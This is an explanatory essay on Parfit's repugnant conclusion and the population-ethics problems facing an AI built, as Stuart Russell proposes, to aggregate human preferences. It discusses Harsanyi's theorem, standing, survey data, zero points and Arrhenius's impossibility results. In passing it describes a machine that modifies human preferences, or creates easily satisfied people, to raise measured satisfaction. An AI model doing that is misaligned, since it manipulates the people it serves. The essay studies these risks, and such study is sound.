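# Parfit's repugnant conclusion and AI that aggregates human preferences

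## Russell's proposal and the problem of population size

The repugnant conclusion is the claim that for any population of very happy people, there is a better, much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. It belongs to population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named it in 1984, and philosophers still disagree about whether to accept it or how to escape it. It bears on artificial intelligence because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed building machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. A powerful machine like this would sometimes have to choose between futures with different numbers of people, and the simplest way of adding up what people want can lead directly to Parfit's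 conclusion.

Russell's proposal concerns utility, a number representing how strongly a person prefers an outcome. Parfit's argument is about welfare, which is how good a life is for the person living it, with zero marking a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Some of the difficulty comes from confusing the two.

### A machine that serves preferences

In *Human Compatible* (2019, p. 173), Russell sets out three principles for AI: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behavior. These preferences cover anything a person might care about, however far off. To illustrate, Russell imagines a person watching two films, each showing in full a future life they might lead, and choosing the life they would prefer.

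The formal version of Russell's proposal is the assistance game. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the simplest case, with one human and one robot. The human knows the reward function, which assigns a payoff to each outcome. The robot must maximize this function without knowing it, so it starts with a probability distribution over what the human might want and revises that distribution as the two interact.

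A robot that is uncertain how much a plan is worth to its owner can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it gives the plan a 60% chance of being worth +5 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of +1. If the robot proposes the plan and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the expected value rises to +3, because the owner would stop the plan in the bad case, which then yields zero. But this assumes the owner knows which case is real, and it is not obvious that any owner knows how many people there ought to be.

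### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

Most important decisions affect more than one person. Russell's first approximation is to treat everyone equally (p. 174). He immediately adds that perhaps the most important caveat concerns people not yet born, who may be vast in number.

Russell turns to the economist John Harsanyi for the theory behind equal treatment. Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. Earlier utilitarians tended to say what people ought to want, whether pleasure, intellectual pleasure or the contemplation of beauty. Harsanyi left that to each person, with two reservations that Russell reports (p. 220). Harsanyi recognized that people's short-term desires can conflict with their deeper preferences, and he held that the wishes of those who want others to suffer should not count.

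Harsanyi also had a proof, the social aggregation theorem of 1955. Mongin (1994) states it compactly. It has two assumptions:

- Each individual, and also the observer who decides on the group's behalf, has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which means that each ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- If every individual is indifferent between two options, the observer is indifferent too (economists call this Pareto indifference).

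Then the observer's utility u must take the form

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

In rough outline, the argument starts from Pareto indifference, which requires the observer to give the same score to any two options that give every person the same utility. The observer's score therefore depends only on the list of personal utilities. A fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities, and the observer's score for the gamble must likewise be the average of the scores for the two outcomes. Only a weighted sum of the personal utilities plus a constant meets this condition for every gamble.

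Harsanyi's theorem does not require the weights to be equal. He argues for equal weights separately, on the ground that an impersonal observer should favor no one. Russell notes (pages 220 and 221) that the theorem also assumes everyone shares the same prior beliefs about the world. If they don't, each person's weight must change over time according to how well that person's beliefs match events.

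The theorem is limited to a fixed list of n people, each with a utility for every option under comparison. For such a list, maximizing the sum of utilities is equivalent to maximizing the average, since the sum is the average multiplied by n, and n is constant. Russell switches without comment from the sum of everyone's utilities on page 219 to the average across a population on page 220, which is harmless up to that point in the book.

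Adding up welfare and averaging it can lead to different rankings when population size varies. The survey article *Population Ethics* compares a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. The total view, on which the better population is the one with the larger sum of welfare, ranks them equally because both contain 1,000 units. The average view, on which the better population is the one with higher welfare per person, prefers the smaller world. If the larger world were at level 6 instead, the total view would prefer it, by 1,200 units to 1,000, while the average view would still prefer the smaller world, by 10 units per person to 6.

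Harsanyi's theorem cannot break the tie, partly because it assumes a fixed list of people and partly because the zero on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer. Subtracting 3 from everyone's number in the last example changes the sums to 700 and 600, so the smaller world now wins on the total as well. With a fixed population, the same subtraction lowers every option's total equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A machine that adds up utilities across different populations therefore needs a zero point, the level at which an added life leaves the total unchanged, and people's preferences among gambles do not supply one.

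### From Thanos to Parfit

Russell begins discussing population size on page 224 with the example of Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, who thinks that if half the population vanished, everyone left would be more than twice as happy. Russell calls this calculation naïve. He then says that the British philosopher Henry Sidgwick, "in apparent agreement with Thanos", concluded in 1874 that the population should be adjusted until total happiness is at its maximum.

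Sidgwick and Thanos agree less than that suggests. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick rejects the view, which he attributes to economists of the school of Malthus, that population should stop growing where average happiness is highest. He thinks it should stop where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is highest, so if the average stays the same, a larger population is better. Thanos's plan passes this test only if his forecast is true. Ten people at happiness level 4 have a total of 40. If five survivors reach level 9, the total rises to 45, and Sidgwick would prefer the smaller population. If they reach only level 7, the total falls to 35, and he would keep all ten people even though the average has risen.

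Russell turns to Parfit's argument on page 225. He says that, for any situation with N very happy people, utilitarian principles favor one with 2N people who are ever so slightly less happy. He finds this highly plausible. But the same step can be repeated with the 2N people, then with 4N, and so on, until it favors a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, takes a larger first step. Outcome B contains twice as many people as outcome A, all of them worse off, but each life in B is more than half as worth living as a life in A. On the total view B is better, just as two bottles more than half full hold more than one full bottle. Repeating this step through C and D eventually leads to Z, an enormous population in which each life contains very little happiness. The formal statement is that for any population of at least ten billion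 people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

Russell's gentle steps are closer to the Continuum Argument in Parfit's *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). Its main premise is that a large enough increase in population can outweigh any slight loss in everyone's quality of life. If each world in the series is better than the one before it, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last world is better than the first.

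In a numerical example of the slope, ten billion people start at welfare 100, and each doubling of the population cuts everyone's welfare by 5%.

| Doublings | People | Welfare per person | Total welfare (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 billion | 95 | 1.9 |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | 59.9 | about 610 |
| 45 | about 3.5 × 10²³ | 9.9 | about 3.5 × 10¹² |
| 90 | about 1.2 × 10³⁷ | 0.99 | about 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

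Each doubling of the population multiplies total welfare by 2 × 0.95, or 1.9. After ninety doublings, welfare per person has fallen from 100 to just under 1, while total welfare has grown about 10²⁵-fold. The argument doesn't depend on the 5% figure, because on the total view any doubling that lowers welfare per person by less than half is an improvement.

Russell slightly misstates Parfit's conclusion when he describes the vast population as the *most desirable* situation. Parfit's formal statement is only that some larger population would be better than the happy one. Without a limit on resources, no population is best on the total view, because a ninety-first doubling would be better still.

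A single step from A to B is less plausible than Russell makes out, at least for Parfit's coarser version. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) reports that most people think B is worse than A, but it also shows why that belief is hard to keep. Suppose A+ is A plus a separate group whose lives are well worth living but less good than those of the original people. Most people would not say that A+ is worse than A, since that means wishing the extra group had never lived. If the two groups are then made equal, with the worse-off gaining more than the better-off lose, the result is B, which looks like an improvement on A+. So B is better than something that is no worse than A. This argument does not assume the total view, so giving up adding welfare across people is not enough for a designer to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

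Russell writes that Parfit struggled for over thirty years to find a solution, "without success", but Parfit's own final verdict was different. In 2016 Parfit argued that very different goods are often only roughly comparable. Being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor may be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the first is plainly worse than the third. So a series of steps, each to something no worse, can still end in something worse. Each step down from A might then lead to a world that is neither better nor worse than the one before, while Z is worse than A. *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the Slightly Less Repugnant Conclusion* (2018) replies that Parfit's view still implies a conclusion nearly identical to the one he wanted to avoid. Russell's "without success" is fair if it means that nobody has found an answer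 that settles the dispute.

### Better is not the same as feasible

Parfit accepts that nobody will ever face a choice between A and Z, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the repugnant conclusion is about which population would be better, whether or not anyone could bring it about. He distinguishes cases that would require different laws of nature from cases that are "merely technically impossible", and puts Z in the second group because it would only require different assumptions about resources. If Z is clearly worse than A, a principle that ranks Z higher is wrong no matter how many people the planet can support.

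What a machine would recommend depends partly on which populations are feasible. Parfit notes that many resources go into bringing a life up to the point where it begins to be worth living, and those resources add nothing to the total. In an invented economy with 1,000 units of resources, shared equally, a person needs 5 units to reach zero welfare and has welfare equal to the square root of whatever they get beyond that. With 199 people, each life is barely worth living (0.16) and the total is about 32. The total peaks at about 224 with 100 people, who have welfare of about 2.2 each, so this population is best on the total view. On the average view, the best population is one person, who gets all the resources.

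That is reassuring about the total view only while the resources needed for a minimally decent life stay the same. This requirement is a technical limit, which capable machines might lower. If technology cut it from 5 units to 0.05, total welfare would peak at 10,000 people with welfare of about 0.22 each.

### Why Russell thinks it urgent

Russell explains on page 225 that the problem matters because machines with enough foresight may consider courses of action that lead to different population sizes, as the Chinese government did with its one-child policy in 1979. He expects people to ask AI systems for help with climate change, and some of the solutions may limit or even reduce population. But if larger populations are better and the welfare of people centuries from now carries significant weight, humanity would need to work much harder at settling space.

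So he fears that a machine's calculations might lead either to the repugnant conclusion or to the opposite error, a tiny population of optimally happy people. The invented economy above shows how easily the average view leads to the second error.

Russell suspects that "we are missing some fundamental axioms", comparable to the axioms of rational choice for a single person, and his note cites a 2019 paper by Peter Eckersley on axiomatic approaches. The comparison is attractive because von Neumann and Morgenstern turned a vague notion of rational preference into a short list of conditions. In population ethics, however, impossibility theorems show that the intuitive conditions already conflict, so one of them has to be dropped, and adding another cannot help. On page 226 Russell doubts that averaging over moral theories is an adequate alternative, and he wants the matter resolved before anyone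 entrusts such decisions to machines.

Russell's later statements leave the question about where the book left it. His 2022 essay lists the open problems of aggregation as the preferences of evil individuals, relative preferences such as the wish for status, and the comparison of one person's preferences with another's. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a shorter essay, names the same three, and neither essay includes population size. Cheng's (2025) *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that in a talk at Oxford on 27 February 2025, Russell asked how AI systems should weight the preferences of future generations. That question differs slightly from the one on page 225, because a weight applies to people whose existence is already settled, whereas a machine advising on climate policy or the settlement of space would help decide who those people are.

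## Deciding whose preferences count

A machine that adds up people's preferences needs a rule for whose preferences to include. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing and argues that designers have to answer it before the machine starts work. They can't leave it to the machine, because any procedure for asking people who should count has to begin by asking somebody. For example, American women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

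When a decision affects who will be born, a designer has three main options for whose preferences the AI counts. It could count only people alive now. It could count people alive now and future people who will exist whatever it decides. Or it could count everyone who exists in the outcome it chooses, including people who exist only because of that choice.

Whose preferences count can determine which plan is chosen. Suppose ten people are alive and there are three possible plans. The same five people will be conceived next year under every plan, but each plan leads to a different set of people after that. Suppose also that each person's utility excludes any concern for others and, for now, that the zero point is known.

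| Plan | Ten people alive now | Five people conceived under every plan | People conceived only under this plan | Sum: alive now | Sum: exist under every plan | Sum: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | 8 each | 2 each | none | **80** | 90 | 90 |
| Save | 7 each | 8 each | 10 people at 8 | 70 | **110** | 190 |
| Expand | 6 each | 5 each | 200 people at 1 | 60 | 85 | **285** |

Each way of counting picks a different plan.

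### People alive now

Russell takes the narrowest option. On page 241 of *Human Compatible* he writes that his three principles require machines to implement "the current preferences of current humans", rather than one idealized set of preferences or those of designers who may be long dead. The set of people whose preferences count therefore changes over time. In a note to the passage, he imagines the humans of 2019 building machines that will still obey 2019 preferences in 2099, and compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments. He thinks the humans of 2099 should be able to override the 2019 preferences after suitable deliberation, since they and their descendants will live with the consequences.

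That gives the people of 2099 a say in 2099, but not in 2019, when a machine's advice might determine how many of them there will be and who they will be. Before 2099, they count only if people already alive care about them. Russell is content with a similar arrangement for animals, in which the machine would consider their interests through the humans who care about them.

His model of caring is on page 228. Alice's overall utility is

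U_A = w_A + C_AB · w_B,

where w_A is her own intrinsic well-being, w_B is Bob's, and the caring factor C_AB is how much Bob's well-being matters to her. Russell has two living people in mind, but Bob can just as well stand for people who don't exist yet.

Counting only present people blocks the usual route to the repugnant conclusion. In the example, the machine adds ten utilities for every plan, so a plan can't win simply by adding more people to the sum. But the caring factors can still lead to the conclusion. If each of the ten cares about every later person's well-being with a factor of 0.1, the sums for Spend, Save and Expand are 90, 190 and 285, the same as when everyone is counted, and Expand wins. With a factor of 0.005, the sums are 80.5, 76 and about 71, so Spend wins. If the ten instead care about the *average* well-being of later people, with a factor of 0.5, the sums are 90,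 110 and about 65, so Save wins.

So under this option, the answer to the population question depends on the moral views of present people. Russell seems to see that as a strength. He writes in another note that the approach accommodates individuals' different moral theories without requiring any one of them to be correct.

The drawback is that future people are protected only by the generosity of present ones. In a footnote to *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) warns that methods like the assistance game may already commit designers to something closer to a person-affecting view, because they pool the preferences of existing agents. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. He says this could result in a "dictatorship of the present", the economists' term for a ranking that nothing in the sufficiently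 distant future can change.

Baum has the same worry. He is not very concerned about excluding children (about a quarter of humanity by his figures) as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But this reassurance weakens with each generation, since people tend to value distant generations less than their own, and Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years.

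### People who will exist whatever the machine does

Counting only people who will exist whatever the AI does protects the next generation and gives the AI no credit for creating extra people. But this seemingly fair compromise covers few people in later generations, because the AI's choices can affect who is born.

Parfit's non-identity problem arises because our choices affect who is born. If your parents had conceived a child a few months earlier or later, that child would have come from a different egg and sperm and would not have been you. Large policies affect who is born by changing where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

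In Parfit's main example, a community can conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. By the time life gets worse, no one alive would have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has made none of them worse off, yet most people think it was the wrong choice. A machine that counts only people who exist under both policies would recommend depletion, because it would count people who gain early on but none of those who bear the later losses.

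The problem also arises in ordinary medicine. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* describes contraception as an "impersonal" intervention. A woman who postpones pregnancy until a Zika outbreak has passed may well have a healthier child, but it will be a different child.

This way of counting has another defect, specific to machines that choose from a set of options. In the table, Save wins because five future people exist under every plan. Suppose we add a bad fourth plan that nobody would choose, which delays next year's conceptions by three months. Those five people no longer exist under every plan, so only the ten present people count, and Spend beats Save by 80 to 70. The machine reverses its recommendation because of an option it would never choose. A capable machine will consider many options, so for decisions that reach more than a few years ahead, counting people who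 will exist regardless is nearly the same as counting people alive now.

### What present people want

Much then depends on what present people think about population size. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments on this question with 5,776 American participants. Most used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss).

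Many philosophers find it natural to think that adding a happy person is morally neutral. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* illustrates this with John Broome's case of a couple who stay childless because their own lives will go better that way. Few people think the couple are ignoring even a slight moral reason to have a child for the child's sake. But participants in the paper's experiments did not treat new people as neutral. In one study, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people at level 0 and rated the effect of adding one more, with 4 meaning no difference and 7 meaning much better. The average rating was 5.06 for a person at +100 and 3.08 for a person at −100, so participants considered adding the first about as good as adding the second was bad.

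Another 789 people compared civilizations that would last for millions of years without crowding or shortages, and their preference for the larger one weakened as the populations grew. On the scale, 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the larger civilization. Where everyone was happy, the average was 5.12 for 10,000 people against 1,000, 4.33 for ten million against one million, and 3.71 for ten billion against one billion, which is a slight preference for the smaller civilization. The median ideal size was 1.5 million people. Some participants commented that they worried about overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out.

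When participants had to choose between a larger population and a happier one, their answers fell between the total view and the average view. Given 1,000 people at +100, they preferred 100,000 people at +90, were roughly indifferent to 100,000 at +70, and rejected 100,000 at +50. They still rejected the larger population when it had a billion people at +50, which gave it 500,000 times the total happiness of the smaller one. A life at +50 is far better than one barely worth living, so these participants would presumably have disliked Parfit's Z even more.

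In the oddest result, participants compared two worlds of miserable people. One had 1,000 people at −100, and the other had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants preferred the second world, which has a better average (−95) but nearly twice as much suffering. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for such people to come into existence, participants said it was bad.

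Later work finds more support for maximizing totals. In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) asked 115 British adults to divide a budget between two groups. In 12 of the 22 rounds, participants also chose whether one of the groups would exist. The researchers estimate that 63.3% of participants maximized total health and 21.5% maximized average health. Just over half (54.4%) would add people only if the added people's health reached some level above the bottom of the scale.

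But *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a British survey of 198 people that points the other way. In it, 69% preferred two million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75 years, even though the second population would live 24 times as many years in total. The preference began to reverse once lives reached 150 years.

The wording of a question can matter more than the differences between people. In one of the American experiments, participants thought on average that about 75% of a population had to be extremely happy, and no more than 25% extremely unhappy, for its existence to be better than nothing, a ratio of three to one. When researchers instead asked what ratio would make people willing to push a button to create a new world, the average was roughly 100 to one, according to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority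 on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group. An AI advising on space settlement would face a question much closer to the one about creating a new world.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the American experiments but says some of their results seem contradictory. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, he has only weak confidence in the finding that adding happy people is as good as adding unhappy people is bad, because he expects the answer to depend on which populations people are choosing between. One of the researchers is also cautious, writing in the comments on *The psychology of population ethics* that most people have never thought about these questions.

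A machine that learned from side-by-side comparisons could conclude that the way to improve a miserable world is to add people who are slightly less miserable, while one that learned from general questions would conclude the opposite. Russell's approach leaves some room for discounting such answers as mistakes. He points out that when the Go champion Lee Sedol played moves that guaranteed defeat against the program AlphaGo, nobody should have inferred that he wanted to lose. Caviola and colleagues did find that people told to think carefully gave less weight to average happiness, but even these people preferred the enlarged miserable world. The rules of Go determine which moves lose, but classifying an answer about populations as a mistake requires some prior information about the right answer, which the machine was supposed to learn from people.

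### What a created preference is worth

If the AI counts the preferences of everyone who would exist in the outcome it chooses, it includes future people's own preferences and avoids this dependence on present opinion. But it can then also raise total preference satisfaction by creating new preferences in order to satisfy them, and it is doubtful that doing so achieves anything.

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines an offer to make someone an addict. The addict will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for a drug, and a free and unlimited supply will satisfy it at once. The drug gives no pleasure, and the desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet. Hardly anyone would want this addiction, though it would be a huge benefit if satisfying more strong desires always made a life better. Parfit proposes counting only what he calls global preferences, which are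 about one's life as a whole or a large part of it, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction.

This works for people who already exist, because they have views about which desires to acquire. It works much less well for a person the machine creates, who had no earlier view to override and may be content with their life as a whole.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) that creating a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not creating it. Suppose someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Fehige thinks this does Kate no good. In his view, only frustrated preferences affect the value of an outcome, by making it worse.

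Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, described a similar idea as a moral ledger in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993). Creating a preference enters a debit, and satisfying it cancels the debit. A new person with preferences of total strength 100, all satisfied, contributes −100 + 100 = 0. If 1% of that total goes unsatisfied, the contribution is −1.

Singer himself raised the main objection to the debit view. Every real life includes some disappointment, so the view implies that it is wrong, other things being equal, to have a child who will be very happy and get nearly everything they want. It also implies that a world in which nobody is ever born would be better than a flourishing one. Fehige accepts that a life with any frustrated preferences makes things worse, other things being equal. He can add that other things are seldom equal, since people alive now want children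 and want humanity to continue, and those wishes count. But the value of a happy future then depends once more on whether present people want it. His position also conflicts with the survey answers, in which respondents judged that adding a happy person made the world better.

Giving created preferences full value creates a different problem. Suppose a machine has 1,000 units of resources. A person with ordinary ambitions needs 100 units to reach a utility of 10. A person who wants only a warm room and a familiar song reaches a utility of 1 with 1 unit. The machine can create ten ambitious people, for a total utility of 100, or a thousand easily satisfied ones, for a total of 1,000. If it can influence what people want, through their genes or upbringing, maximizing total utility favors making them want very little.

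Russell recognizes this incentive for people who already exist. He says a machine might modify human preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as happened when social media systems optimized for clicks (p. 243). He suggests that machines could learn which ways of changing preferences people find acceptable, such as experiencing other cultures or setting aside time for introspection. Nobody can ask people who don't exist yet which ways they would accept. Designers could switch from utility to welfare and declare that a life of warm rooms and songs isn't good enough. But then they would be deciding what a good life is, which Russell says AI researchers should definitely not do.

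### Where zero lies

Comparing different populations by their total utility still requires a zero point, which people's choices among gambles don't supply. Ten people at a utility of 5 have a higher total than twenty at 2, by 50 to 40. Adding 3 to everyone's utility changes nobody's choices, but it gives the twenty the higher total, by 100 to 80.

More observation won't directly help, because everyone whose behavior the machine can study already exists, and none of them ever chose between living and never having lived. People do choose whether to have children, but Broome's couple stayed childless for their own sake, so their decision isn't evidence of whether their child's life would have been worth living.

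Asking people where the zero level is doesn't work very well either. In the American study that compared quality with size, the instructions defined level 0 as feeling neither good nor bad, but 159 of the 622 recruits failed a question about what it meant. Most of the 159 thought it meant extreme unhappiness. In another of the experiments, 67 people refused to accept that lives at negative levels are not worth living.

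Researchers set the zero point differently. Allanson and Robson set it at the worst health a participant can imagine. Their largest group, 39.2%, maximized total health and had a threshold of zero. Taken literally, this means they would add people whose health is barely better than the worst they can imagine. On this scale, someone with a positive threshold may only mean that some lives are too bad to start.

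In note 17 to the chapter, Russell suggests a possible fix, which he credits to the mathematician John Isbell. Immediate death gets a utility of 0 and a maximally happy life gets a utility of 1. With these two points fixed, nobody can add 3 to Alice's utility, and her choices can determine the rest of her scale. If she is indifferent between her present prospects and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best life and a 10% chance of immediate death, her utility is 0.9.

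Russell offers the rule for a different purpose, comparing one living person's utilities with another's, and it doesn't work well here. Preferring to go on living is different from having a life that was worth starting. A man in constant pain may want to live because his children need him, and still think it would be wrong to create someone in his condition. A woman of ninety who has had a wonderful life may not mind whether she dies tonight, so her utility under the rule is 0.

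The choice of zero point can change which population ranks higher. For example, if one population has 100 people at 0.9 and another has 1,000 people at 0.1, the larger one has the higher total, 100 to 90, when immediate death counts as zero. But if a life is worth starting only above 0.2, and welfare is measured from that level, the totals are 70 for the smaller population and −100 for the larger one.

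Isbell's scale also makes it more attractive to create people who are easily satisfied, since it gives everyone the same maximum of 1 however little they want. Even if immediate death were the right zero, a life only slightly preferable to it would still add to the total, so 10,001 people at 0.01 would have a higher total (100.01) than 100 people at the maximum (100).

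## Choosing a rule for comparing populations

Once a machine can put a number on how good each possible life would be, it still needs a rule for ranking populations. One plan might lead to ten billion such numbers and another to three billion, and the rule has to determine which list is better. Three of the main candidates are simple formulas. For n people with welfare w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, the value of the population is:

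- on the total view, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- on the average view, (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n
- on the critical-level view, (w₁ − k) + (w₂ − k) + … + (wₙ − k), where k is a fixed positive threshold.

Person-affecting views have no such formula, because they compare two outcomes by what happens to particular people in each.

### One budget, three populations

Suppose a machine is planning a settlement with 27.18 billion units of resources, which the settlers will share equally. A person who gets c units has welfare ln(c), the natural logarithm of c. A life with one unit is therefore neutral, and each further unit adds less welfare than the one before.

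| People | Resources each | Welfare each | Total welfare | Total above a critical level of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.18 billion | **24.03** | 24 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 27.18 | 3.30 | 3.30 billion | 2.30 billion |
| 3.68 billion | 7.39 | 2.00 | 7.36 billion | **3.68 billion** |
| 10 billion | 2.72 | 1.00 | **10 billion** | 0 |
| 20 billion | 1.36 | 0.31 | 6.1 billion | −13.9 billion |

On the total view, the machine creates 10 billion people at welfare 1, because total welfare is highest when each person gets about 2.718 units of resources, whatever the size of the budget. If the machine later doubled the resources, it would double the population and leave everyone at welfare 1.

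A critical level of 1 results in about 3.7 billion people at welfare 2. Welfare in this economy is always one unit above the critical level, so by choosing the level, the designer also determines how good people's lives will be.

The average view again favors a single person who owns everything, which is the kind of tiny population Russell fears. The total view leads toward the repugnant conclusion, which he also fears, though a welfare of 1 is still some way above neutral.

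### The price of each rule

The total view implies the repugnant conclusion and a harsher version of it. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) defines the very repugnant conclusion as the claim that for any population of very happy people, and any number of people in misery, there is a better population made up of those miserable people and others whose lives are barely worth living. For example, a million people at a welfare level of 100 have a total of 100 million. A million people at −100 and 201 million at 1 have a total of 101 million, so a machine that adds up welfare would choose the second population.

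Defenders of the total view reply that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. *Population Ethics* lists several reasons. People are bad at grasping that many small values can add up to a large one. They may picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition it is good. They may also imagine themselves as members of each population and favor the one where they would be happier. But these reasons don't fully explain the intuitions, because the American survey participants also preferred smaller, happier populations when the numbers were modest and all the lives were clearly good.

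The average view can imply that people should add miserable people to a miserable world. In one of Parfit's cases, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and the tyrants who torment them truthfully say that their victims' children would suffer slightly less. Having the children would raise the average, so on this view the victims ought to have them.

When average welfare is high, the average view can favor adding people with negative welfare over adding people with positive welfare, even though neither addition affects anyone else. Arrhenius (2000) calls this the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. For example, if one person has a welfare of 100, adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 49.5. Given these two options, a machine maximizing the average would create the person at −1, whose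 life is not worth living.

Few moral philosophers defend the average view. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise that multiplies the average by a number that grows with the population but never passes a ceiling. Extra people then matter a lot in a small population and very little in a large one. Arrhenius tests it on the same case, with each additional person counting for 90% as much as the one before. Adding the two happy people gives a value of about 92, and adding the unhappy one gives about 94. The compromise therefore ranks adding the unhappy person higher, so it also leads to the sadistic conclusion.

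The critical-level view, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, avoids the repugnant conclusion if the critical level, k, is high enough, because lives barely worth living then subtract value. But enough of these lives can subtract more value than any given amount of misery. If k is 5, a person at 4 counts as −1 and a person at −100 counts as −105. On this view, a million people at −100 (a total of −105 million) are better than 106 million people at 4 (a total of −106 million).

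Defenders of the critical-level view accept that adding lives worth living can make things worse, because they find the repugnant conclusion harder to believe. *Population Ethics* points out that "sadistic" is a misleading label, since the view counts mediocre lives as bad but never counts misery as good. The objection to the name is fair, but the view can still rank adding a few miserable lives above adding many mediocre ones.

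Another rule replaces the single threshold with a range. Adding a life whose welfare falls within the range makes an outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. The rule can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion, but it makes the happy world A and the vast drab world Z incomparable, even though most people think A is better.

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting approach by saying that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Most versions add an asymmetry, in which creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not good. A machine using a simple version would rank an empty planet above a settlement of a billion flourishing people and one person whose life is not worth living, because only that one person's life would count.

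Defenders can reply that a happy life is on a par with no life, rather than exactly as good. The machine then no longer ranks the empty planet above the settlement, but it doesn't rank the settlement higher either. The asymmetry is also hard to justify. If misery is bad for a person who would otherwise not have existed, happiness should be good for such a person too, and accepting that leads back toward the total view.

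### Four judgments that conflict

Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. Thomas gives short proofs in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. According to Eckersley, the simplest theorem involves four populations. The value columns below are in millions, except the average.

| Population | Members | Total | Average | Total above a critical level of 5 |
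|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, 100 million at 1 | 201 | 1.99 | −304 |
| B | 101 million at 2 | 202 | 2 | −303 |
| D | 101 million at 3 | 303 | 3 | −202 |

The proof goes round in a circle:

1. A+ is at least as good as A. This follows from Dominance Addition: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
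2. B is at least as good as A+. This follows from Inequality Aversion: if enough people are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to share a level slightly above theirs, even though the best-off lose.
3. D is better than B. This follows from Egalitarian Dominance: if two equal populations have the same size and everyone in one is better off, that one is better.
4. A is at least as good as D. This follows from the Quality Condition: some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

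The first three steps imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the last step. The numbers are examples, since the Quality Condition guarantees only that some happy population is good enough, and Inequality Aversion guarantees only that some number of badly-off people is large enough. If a theory needs bigger populations, the proof works the same way.

The proof assumes transitivity, meaning that "at least as good as" carries over from one step to the next. Completeness, the assumption that any two populations are comparable, matters if someone accepts only that A+ is not worse than A, because it lets us infer that A+ is at least as good as A. Without completeness, Thomas shows only that A is not at least as good as D, so the two might be incomparable.

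A machine that scores every outcome with a single number can't treat two outcomes as incomparable or rank outcomes in a cycle. To respect all four judgments, it would have to score A lower than A. Learning the scores from people doesn't help either. Eckersley argues that human supervisors who compare outcomes two at a time will give the same conflicting answers.

Accepting any of the four views means giving something up. The total view violates the Quality Condition. The average view and the critical-level view violate Dominance Addition, since their values in the table fall from A to A+.

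A simple person-affecting view, which compares two outcomes by adding up the gains and losses of the people who exist in both, gives up transitivity. Suppose the same million people live in all four populations and the same 100 million live in the last three. The view then accepts every step, including the last, that the fourth population is worse than the first, because only the original million exist in both and their welfare falls from 100 to 3. This ranks the populations in a circle, so a machine choosing among all four has no best option.

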